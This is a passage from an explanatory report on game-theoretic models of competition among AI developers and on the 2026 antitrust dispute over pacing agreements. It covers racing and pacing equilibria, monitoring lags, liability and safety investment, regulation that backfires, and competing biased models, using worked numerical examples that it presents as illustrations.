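Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and can rely on the other's, as the two operators did when neither bought a safeguard. The breaches of 2026 were much smaller than the disasters in these models, but they involved several developers' agents, so the danger didn't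 come only from the leading developer.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

Adding a firm to the original model also adds another team's worth of ability, whereas breaking up a large company divides the same staff and computers among several owners. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied the second case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for firms pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up.

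They also found a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth $10 billion to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm $20 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even the winner then expects to lose $2 billion. One of five equal firms has a 20% chance of winning, so it expects to lose $6.8 billion by racing. If it withdraws and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 38%, it expects to lose $7.6 billion. It therefore keeps racing, although it would lose nothing if all five stopped.

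This may help explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing heavily in the technology, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work. That's plausible, but someone who simply wanted to win would behave in much the same way.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in this model, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because they can spend on both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated industry. But the cutoff for "few" depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody can yet use it to tell whether, say, five developers are too many.

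Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each developer races harder when there are more of them, in a model where safety effort is fixed and developers choose only how fast to do research. This result holds if the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. A developer that slows down can then reduce only its own share of the danger, which is a third with three developers and a fifth with five, but it bears the full loss from its delay. If each new developer adds a full danger of its own, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

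Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead by hurrying, so the developers slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are most dangerous when they are level, because their teams know only how capable their rivals are and can still win by cutting safety, while Gan's developers give away any lead as soon as they gain it. Real open source falls short of this ideal, as Gan acknowledges, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

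### Cheaper computing power

Developers need computing power to make their systems more capable and also to make them safer, so its price could affect safety either way. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each firm buys an amount $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Performance is $p$, and $s$ is now the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing power, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

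If a price cut leads a firm to double both amounts, its odds are multiplied by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and the starting odds are 9 to 1, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1 when $\theta = 0.5$ but worsen to about 6.4 to 1 when $\theta = 2$. A firm might not double both amounts, so Jensen and colleagues computed what identical competing firms would choose. Cheaper computing power again raised safety when $\theta$ was below $\alpha/\beta$ and lowered it when $\theta$ was above. They tested this at many values but did not prove it.

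The value of $\theta$ can even be negative if customers want only products that are both capable and safe, as they might with driverless cars. It is hard to tell which side of the threshold frontier AI developers are on. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

A government could also offer cheap computing power to one firm. A small discount may make a race more dangerous, but a very large one can leave the other firms unable to compete, so the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the favoured firm gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win, which is doubtful for a company with paying customers. Favouring the more cautious firm can also backfire, because a less cautious rival may neglect safety to keep up.

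### When firms can afford to be careful

All these results depend on how much firms gain by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, admit that this gain may be small. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see which rules regulators adopt. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely. A company with a narrow lead would still have a reason to hurry, though a weaker one as its lead grew.

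*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. Firms may rush to gain the advantage of being first, particularly when their technologies are similar. They may also hold back to learn from a rival's trial at the rival's expense, so a delay does not prove that a firm has put safety ahead of profit.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety. Suppose two developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend two months on a safety test. If both test, each earns $10 million. If both skip it, each earns $4 million. If only one tests, it earns nothing and the other earns $8 million. A developer should test only if it thinks the other is more than 67% likely to test. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

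| Condition | Change in the example | How likely the other must be to test |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None; each developer is simply more confident in the other | 67% |
| Larger shared gain from care | Both earn $14 million if both test | 40% |
| Smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone | It earns $3 million instead of nothing | 33% |
| Smaller gain for a developer that skips the test alone | It earns $5 million instead of $8 million | 44% |
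| Larger shared loss from carelessness | Both earn $1 million if both skip the test | 33% |

Trust between developers helps only if the other conditions are favorable enough. For example, if a developer could earn $12 million by skipping the test while the other ran it, each would skip it even if certain that the other would test.

### A checklist

The models suggest five things to check before concluding that competition is lowering safety in an industry.

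1. Estimate what a firm gains by arriving first, and compare it with what the firm would lose in a disaster. Patents, scarce computer chips and customers who find it costly to switch all increase the prize. Rivals that can copy a product within weeks reduce it. A firm that could walk away from the damage has less reason to be careful, however small the prize.

2. Find out how much time a firm saves by skipping safety work, relative to the other differences between competitors. A two-month test costs little if the leader is a year ahead for other reasons. It costs far more if rivals release new models every two months.

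3. Measure how close the rivals are and whether a small lead usually decides who wins. The most dangerous combination is a close race that a small advantage can settle. A wide gap may calm the leader without calming everyone else, judging by an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

4. Establish what each firm knows about the others. Published test results can calm rivals that are far apart and alarm rivals that are close. It also matters whether firms can see and answer one another's moves over time, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), because the models above allow each firm only one choice.

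5. Ask how much each firm minds losing to its particular rivals. Joint projects and shared technology make losing easier to accept. Greed isn't the only thing that makes it harder. A developer that sincerely believes its competitor would misuse powerful AI has an $e$ close to 1, and in these models it cuts safety as much as a developer that wants all the profit.

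## Checking whether rivals can slow down together

In most of the race models described so far, each firm chooses its speed or its safety once, without seeing what its rivals do. Real developers can watch one another and change course. This matters when a disaster would harm the whole industry. Each firm has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would end its own business. But its rivals bear part of the extra risk it creates, and it would rather they slowed down instead. Whether firms neglect the danger or hold back depends largely on how each expects the others to respond.

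### Two firms and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within the limit set by current safety knowledge. Beyond that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard $\lambda$ is the rate of such a disaster, so a hazard of 0.03 means roughly a 3% chance per year. Firms are *pacing* when they develop at speed $g$, which keeps them just within the limit.

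Firm $i$ earns profits of $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. If the two are level and both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$. If both pace, they grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. The value of a steadily growing stream of profits is the current profit divided by the discount rate $r$ minus the growth rate. A constant hazard acts like a higher discount rate, because the profits may stop. Per dollar of current profit, then, pacing and racing are worth

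$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, $\lambda$ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one.

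Suppose $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.06$ and $r = 0.06$, with time in years. Profits grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing. Pacing is worth 25 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 33.3 times at a hazard of 0.01 but only 20 times at 0.03, and the two are worth the same at 0.02.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. Its profit growth falls by $(1-g)\alpha$, or 5 percentage points a year in the example. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three ranges.

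| Hazard in the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Racing. Either firm can secure at least the value of racing, so neither will pace forever. |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing. Racing regardless no longer holds up, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing even if its rival never does. |

At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Pacing can hold if each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and races forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fear of a price war helped keep prices high among the pricing agents in much the same way. That harmed customers, but the same mechanism could protect them by keeping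 both firms at the safe speed.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, since firms sacrifice less growth by staying within the limit it sets. If $g$ rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.008 and 0.02, and at a hazard of 0.03 the firms would no longer settle into racing. Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If both are already well past the safe limit, the danger continues even during a pause. At $g = 0.5$ and a hazard of 0.03, both would then wait for safety to catch up if that took no more than about five years, and would prefer to race if it took longer.

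Firms that cooperate aren't always cautious, either. At the same hazard of 0.03, the two could earn more by taking turns racing ahead than by pacing, which would bring back the risk of disaster. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also had to pay for harm to outsiders, they would have a stronger reason to pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. To study this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a lag of $L$ years between building a model and deploying it, and a rival sees the model only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks away can race unnoticed for $L$ years and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other firm responds.

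At a hazard of 0.03 in the example, breaking away is worth $50 - 30e^{-0.02L}$ times current profit, where $L$ is the lag in years. This value is 20 with no lag and rises to 25, the value of pacing, at a lag of 9.1 years, so pacing can survive any shorter lag. At a hazard of 0.021, the longest tolerable lag is only about ten months, because firms then barely prefer pacing to racing and have little to lose by cheating.

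Openness matters most between the two cutoffs. Below the lower one, no amount of openness sustains pacing. At or above the upper one, pacing is possible however long the lag, though racing is also possible unless the lag is zero. Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by working inside each developer and reporting on its unreleased models.

### When stopping is permanent

A firm can more easily risk a pause if it can resume later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop permanently. In this model, only further advances create danger, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of capability. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

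If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches $\alpha$, given the same profit function as before. At that point, a firm would choose to stop even if its rival stood still. Either firm can stop first without falling behind, because the other will see this and stop too.

Perfect monitoring prevents an endless race, but without an agreement the firms still stop later than they would choose together. If they decided jointly, they would take into account the profits that each firm's progress takes from the other, so both would stop when the hazard reached $\alpha - \beta$. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.02 and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$. Acting separately, the firms stop after 8.0 years, with a 33% chance that disaster has struck by then. Acting together, they would stop after 3.5 years, with a chance of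 about 10%.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped make things worse, because the firm that stops first loses ground until the other finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. If the delay is shorter, they eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. As the delay gets shorter, the amount by which they overshoot the limit shrinks roughly in proportion.

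Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping together. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a reckless competitor that will never stop. They could agree to stop on the same date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news of a rival's actions makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also tempts a firm to keep going past an agreed date while it checks whether the other stopped.

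In one of the paper's numerical examples, disaster would strike after one period of racing on average, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. An agreement to stop on a set date can work if news of a rival's actions takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive. With a delay between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, the firms always race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Stopping is possible with so little trust only because racing is so dangerous in this example. The exact numbers matter less than the finding that modestly better monitoring can break an agreement that would otherwise work.

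The result also depends on whether a technology stays dangerous after firms stop developing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that if it does, firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing, not just to how high it is. A firm that already faces a severe but steady danger has little future profit to protect, so it may race for longer.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan builds a quantitative model of a race between three developers during a "takeoff", the period that begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before AI reaches the most dangerous levels of capability. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out what all three stood to gain.

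Beyond the ordinary preference for earlier profits, developers hurry because they compete for commercial leadership and because each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds (the hazard externality). Gan describes the combined effect of these two pressures as a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it.

| What developers take into account | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
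|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and a third of the danger they add (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and all of the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the danger they add | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No contest, and all of the danger (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets one research share for all three developers, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Removing the contest from the race first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If developers first take all of their own danger into account, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

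The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer gains 0.25% a month from earlier profits and 2.5% from a better chance of winning, so if it counted all of the danger, it would wait only for a safety benefit of at least 2.75% a month. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much, or 8.25%. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect, so the contest's contribution can't be given as a single percentage.

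These figures describe an assumed scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a 25% risk at full speed, which lowers the contest's contribution to 69% if the contest is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give median risks of 5% to 10%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest could make the model's developers choose the assumed 50% research share.

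Gan also did not measure how strongly real developers value being first. He set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would use half of their computing power for capability research, and the contest's large effect partly follows from that choice. The benefit of delay depends on safety research being productive. If developers learned nothing from it, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow development.

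A common rule might also slow the takeoff less than the 69-month version. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. One developer slowing down alone achieves less. If one of the three cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three.

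### Where the policy results conflict

| Measure | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin* | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common limit on speed | Firms may keep to one voluntarily if the hazard is high enough | Firms would gain by stopping together, earlier than they do separately | Cuts risk sharply, but only if it binds every developer |
| Earlier news of rivals' conduct | Makes pacing easier in the middle range | Usually helps, but can break an agreed stop when trust is low | Not modelled |
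| More or better safety work, with no speed limit | Makes pacing easier | Not modelled | Lowers risk, but developers speed up |

The sharpest disagreement is over voluntary limits. In Gan's model, a pledge to keep to the common research share fails because each developer would gain by breaking it. But his developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff and cannot respond when another speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers keep to the agreement because the others can respond. An outsider judging a real pledge should therefore ask how soon the other firms would notice a breach, and whether they could still catch up by then. If a few months of secret progress would decide the contest, Gan's pessimistic conclusion is the better guide.

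The papers also differ on safety research, because they make different assumptions about danger. In the two-firm model, there is a safe level of capability, and faster safety research raises that level more quickly. Firms can then grow faster without risk, so they give up less by pacing themselves. Gan's model has no safe level. Better safety research makes each step less dangerous, but developers use part of the improvement to go faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if developers kept to their old speed.

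Audits can achieve more when developers also follow a common speed rule. Suppose auditors persuade every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. In Gan's model, the developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%. If they also follow a common speed rule, it falls to 4.1%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but no speed limits. Auditors could do more than the model allows if they also told each developer how far its rivals had got, since that could help the firms coordinate their pace.

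Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which each developer's findings would move all three forward. This would end the contest between them, and it would also remove the hazard externality, because each developer would bear all the danger its research added. Developers would therefore slow down as much as they do under the common rule.

### Foreign rivals

An agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace development but also wanted to widen the American lead over China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The article quotes China Daily's reply that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A country that expects an agreement to hold it back has little reason to join.

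The two-firm model helps show how long a lead would let firms slow down safely. Suppose the American firms are a year of full-speed work ahead of a foreign rival that never slows down. If they work at half speed, the rival catches up in two years. Until then, they can stay within the safe limit and keep first place. After that, the rival determines the level of danger, and the American firms can no longer keep anyone safe by slowing down alone.

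The objection is therefore strongest when the lead is short or the hazard is in the middle range. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains by slowing down even if it expects its rival to race forever. A temporary pause could also give governments time to negotiate, though neither Gan nor the two-firm model shows that they would succeed. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so his common rule looks more effective than a purely American one would be.

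### Incumbents' profits and competition law

Critics also suspect that established companies want to slow down for the money. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Other critics it quotes fear that an exemption from competition law would protect established companies from newcomers.

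An agreement's profitability does not settle whether it is good for the public. Profit-seeking firms slow down only when it is profitable, as it is in the example at a hazard of 0.03, where the agreement also reduces the risk to everyone else. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not include new entrants, and Gan's payoffs leave out customers' losses from slower progress, so neither paper can show that a real agreement would benefit the public. Terms that fix prices, divide up customers or keep out small firms that pose no comparable danger would be grounds for suspicion, since none of them is needed to limit the speed of the most advanced research.

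In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restraints that harm competition, such as limits on output. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

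Lawyers disagree about where safety cooperation becomes illegal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had harmed their own case by talking about slowing down. He said that if they had agreed on safety protocols instead, slower releases would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end. Like the comparison between pacing and racing, the strength of his argument depends on how large the hazard is, and a court would have no reliable figure for that.

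The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as only partial and suggests that companies may need new legislation. US agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

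Cooperating on safety can also reduce it. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly treat a shared safety standard as the most that any of them would do. A standard avoids this problem if it sets only a minimum and leaves each developer free to exceed it.

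Firms can maintain the pacing equilibrium without a contract, as long as they watch one another and respond. American law generally does not punish competitors for acting alike unless they have agreed to do so. But firms that have never discussed a safe speed may not know which one to keep to, and discussing it creates evidence of an agreement. The subscribers' lawsuit relies partly on public statements that rival executives made on the day Amodei published his proposal. A legal speed limit would avoid this problem because developers would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind developers that did not want to slow down.

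## Checking whether customers make competition raise safety

Even without any agreement, developers may take more care if their customers pay for failures and can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose the ready-meal maker can no longer return surplus trays, so a bad night of ordering costs it $200,000. One purchasing agent costs $12,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing such a night. A rival agent costs $18,000 and has a 4% chance. Including expected losses, the first costs $32,000 a year and the second $26,000, so the maker should buy the second. To win the sale back, the first seller must make its agent safer or cut its price by more than half.

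The result is the same if the sellers have to pay for failures. The first seller must then charge $32,000 to cover its costs, and the second can undercut it at $26,000.

### Firms that pay for their accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider pays nothing directly. Everyone maximises profit, and the choices come in this order:

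1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to give its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Let $x$ be the total amount of safety data behind a firm's product. The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own, because it is less relevant to the firm's task. In a simple case of the model, doubling $x$ halves the accident cost per sale. The firm then chooses $x$ to minimise

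$$\frac{Ab}{x} + \lambda x, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \sqrt{\frac{Ab}{\lambda}}$$

Here $b$ is the avoidable accident cost per sale when $x = 1$, $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of data, and $A$ is the profit the firm loses for each dollar added to its cost per sale. The firm adds to the provider's work until it reaches this level, and adds nothing if the provider has already gone further.

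Competition affects safety through $A$. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so competing firms do more safety work than would maximise their combined profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products, scaled so that the level of safety work chosen by two competing firms equals 100.

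| Number of firms | Safety level competing firms choose | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises profit plus customers' gains from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, competition makes the safety level twice what would suit the industry as a whole. This supports the worry about the European carmakers, since firms that coordinated their safety spending for profit would spend less. But the safety level falls by a third as the number of firms rises from two to ten, because each firm sells less when it has more rivals and so gains less from cutting its costs. Competition therefore raises safety here compared with coordination, but adding more rivals often lowers it. The decline can reverse once there are many firms, because the provider's work then serves more customers and may exceed what the firms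 would do themselves.

### Why the provider may do too little

Suppose $300,000 of safety work by the provider would save each of five firms $100,000. The work is worth $500,000 to them, so it should go ahead. But the provider must pay for it before the firms bargain over fees. If it can capture only half of the savings, it receives $250,000, which is $50,000 less than the work cost, so it does not do the work. The firms would gain if each contributed $70,000 in advance, but in Tsoy's model each firm bargains separately and only after the provider has paid for the work.

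When the provider neglects safety but the firms add their own safety work to the model, safety becomes more expensive but doesn't fall, because five firms repeat work that one company could have done once. Safety can fall when the firms add nothing. Flat subscriptions reduce the problem somewhat, because a fee for each unit of text raises a firm's cost on every sale and leaves less for the provider to collect.

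Tsoy compares several remedies:

- A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below the level they would choose. A higher one raises safety, and the provider does at least as much work as before.
- A minimum standard for the provider's model at first only moves work from the firms to the provider. Total safety rises once the provider has to exceed the level that the firms would have reached.
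- Fines increase $b$. In the simple case above, quadrupling the avoidable accident cost doubles the safety level.
- Subsidies reduce the price of safety work. They should go to the firms if the firms are topping up the model, and otherwise to the provider.

Standards and fines cost the government little but reduce profits, and very strict ones may cause the provider to leave the market or firms to stop using the model. Subsidies avoid these problems, but the public pays for them. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly.

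If the provider and each firm also bargain over the firm's own safety work, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover the provider's new costs. The two operators who each bore half of a loss had no such contract, so dividing the loss left both without a safeguard.

These results concern everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, and assumes that the firms are alike and that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of business. The most important assumption for bystanders is that the firms pay for accidents. Under the formula, a firm's safety level halves if it bears only a quarter of the avoidable cost, and if it bears none, it does no safety work of its own.

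### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is less reassuring about minimum standards. In its model, a "generalist" company builds an AI system and a "specialist" company adapts it for one use. The regulator first announces any standards. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the generalist brings the system to safety level $g$, and the specialist raises it to $s$. Customers reward safety, so revenue rises with $s$.

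In their simplest example, revenue equals the product's safety, $s$. The generalist contributes $g$ at a cost of $g^2$, and the specialist contributes the rest at a cost of $(s-g)^2$. If they share revenue equally, each does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. A rule that specialists must reach 0.49 can make the product less safe, because the generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The generalist's revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, and its costs disappear.

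| Rule | Generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety to the level of that standard. A standard of 0.38, for example, would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Standards for both companies can raise safety, as the last row shows. Each company would like the other to do more but cannot rely on a promise unless the law enforces it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

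Tsoy found no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But the timing of the deal is enough to produce the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist agrees to a revenue share before the generalist does any work, so it cannot pay less for a worse system. In Tsoy's model, firms bargain after the provider has done its work, so a provider that leaves them more to do gets a lower fee.

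The problem in the example above disappears if the two companies instead negotiate a flat fee after the generalist has finished, with each getting half of the remaining gain. The generalist still contributes 0.25. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.5 and the product reaches 0.75. Under a standard of 0.74, a generalist that did nothing would reduce the gain to be divided from 0.50 to 0.19 and its own profit from 0.19 to 0.10, so it keeps working.

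A regulator that plans to set standards only for companies that deploy AI should therefore look at their contracts with developers. The danger is greatest when a long contract fixes the developer's share in advance and smaller when customers can renegotiate after seeing how much safety work the model still needs.

### Choosing among biased models

A customer may be able to compare models and still find that every one of them favours its maker. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, showed that competition can sometimes protect the user even then. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own goals:

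$$\left|\,\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $U_i$ is what provider $i$ gains from the user's decision, $u$ is what the user gains, the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is any constant. The inequality must hold for every decision and every state of the world. Under a few further assumptions, the user then gains at most $2\varepsilon$ less in every equilibrium than with one perfectly aligned model. If gains run from 0 to 1 and the best weighted average is off by 0.03, the user gains at most 0.06 less.

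Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor whose AI models come from drug companies. Suppose the doctor has 100 patients. Drug A is right for 60 and drug B for the other 40, but the doctor cannot tell which patients are which without a model's help. Each correct prescription is worth 1 point to the doctor and to each company. Each company also gets 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. These opposite biases cancel out when the two companies' scores are averaged, so the average is always the doctor's score plus 100.

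| What the models do | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives useful advice, so the doctor always prescribes A | 60 | 260 | 60 |
| At least one identifies the right drug | 100 | 220 | 180 |

The maker of A would rather keep the doctor ignorant, but the maker of B gains 120 points by offering an honest model. The two companies gain an average of 40 points, the same as the doctor. The general proof uses the same arithmetic. If the user's gain is an average of the providers' gains, then whenever honest advice would help the user, at least one provider must gain by giving it.

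Now suppose both companies sell drug A and each gets the 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes it. Both score 260 if the doctor stays ignorant and 220 if either model gives honest advice. Neither company has a reason to offer an honest model, and adding ten more companies with the same interest would not change that. Rivals can share a bias even when they sell different drugs. Neither the maker of A nor the maker of B profits when the doctor prescribes nothing, so the doctor may never learn from their competing models that a patient would recover without treatment.

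The guarantee also requires that the user knows how each model behaves before relying on it, and that a perfectly aligned model could have shown the user the best choice. Collina and colleagues relax the second requirement in a version where the user tests all the models and then chooses one.

They also checked whether a suitable average is likely to exist. They reworded one instruction 100 times, had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each wording, and compared the results with its judgments under the original. The best weighted average came much closer to the original judgments than the best single rewording did. Only the size of the improvement is informative, because an average can put all its weight on one rewording and so can't do worse than the best one. Rewordings of a single instruction also probably err in different directions. Averages of models also came closer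 than any single model to real people's answers in opinion surveys, which is better evidence than a comparison with a model's own judgments. But no average can remove a mistake that every model makes, and models from different developers share many of their mistakes.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users with different goals. The guarantee still holds if providers can treat each user differently, but it can fail if each provider must treat everyone the same. Suppose two providers' models have information on what rents a local market will bear. The first provider gains 1 point if landlords learn this and loses 2 if tenants do, and the second has the same payoffs with the groups swapped. With separate policies, the first provider informs landlords and the second informs tenants. With one policy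 for everyone, either provider would lose a point overall by sharing the information, so both may withhold it and leave both groups uninformed.

Providers cannot easily treat users differently if anyone can download their model or if their service does not identify users. Providers of personalised services can, but they need a good deal of information about their users.

Both papers are about serving users. Even if competition produced a purchasing agent that served the ready-meal maker's interests perfectly, the thirty lorries could still block the flower wholesaler's vans.

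### Prices as a check on AI agents

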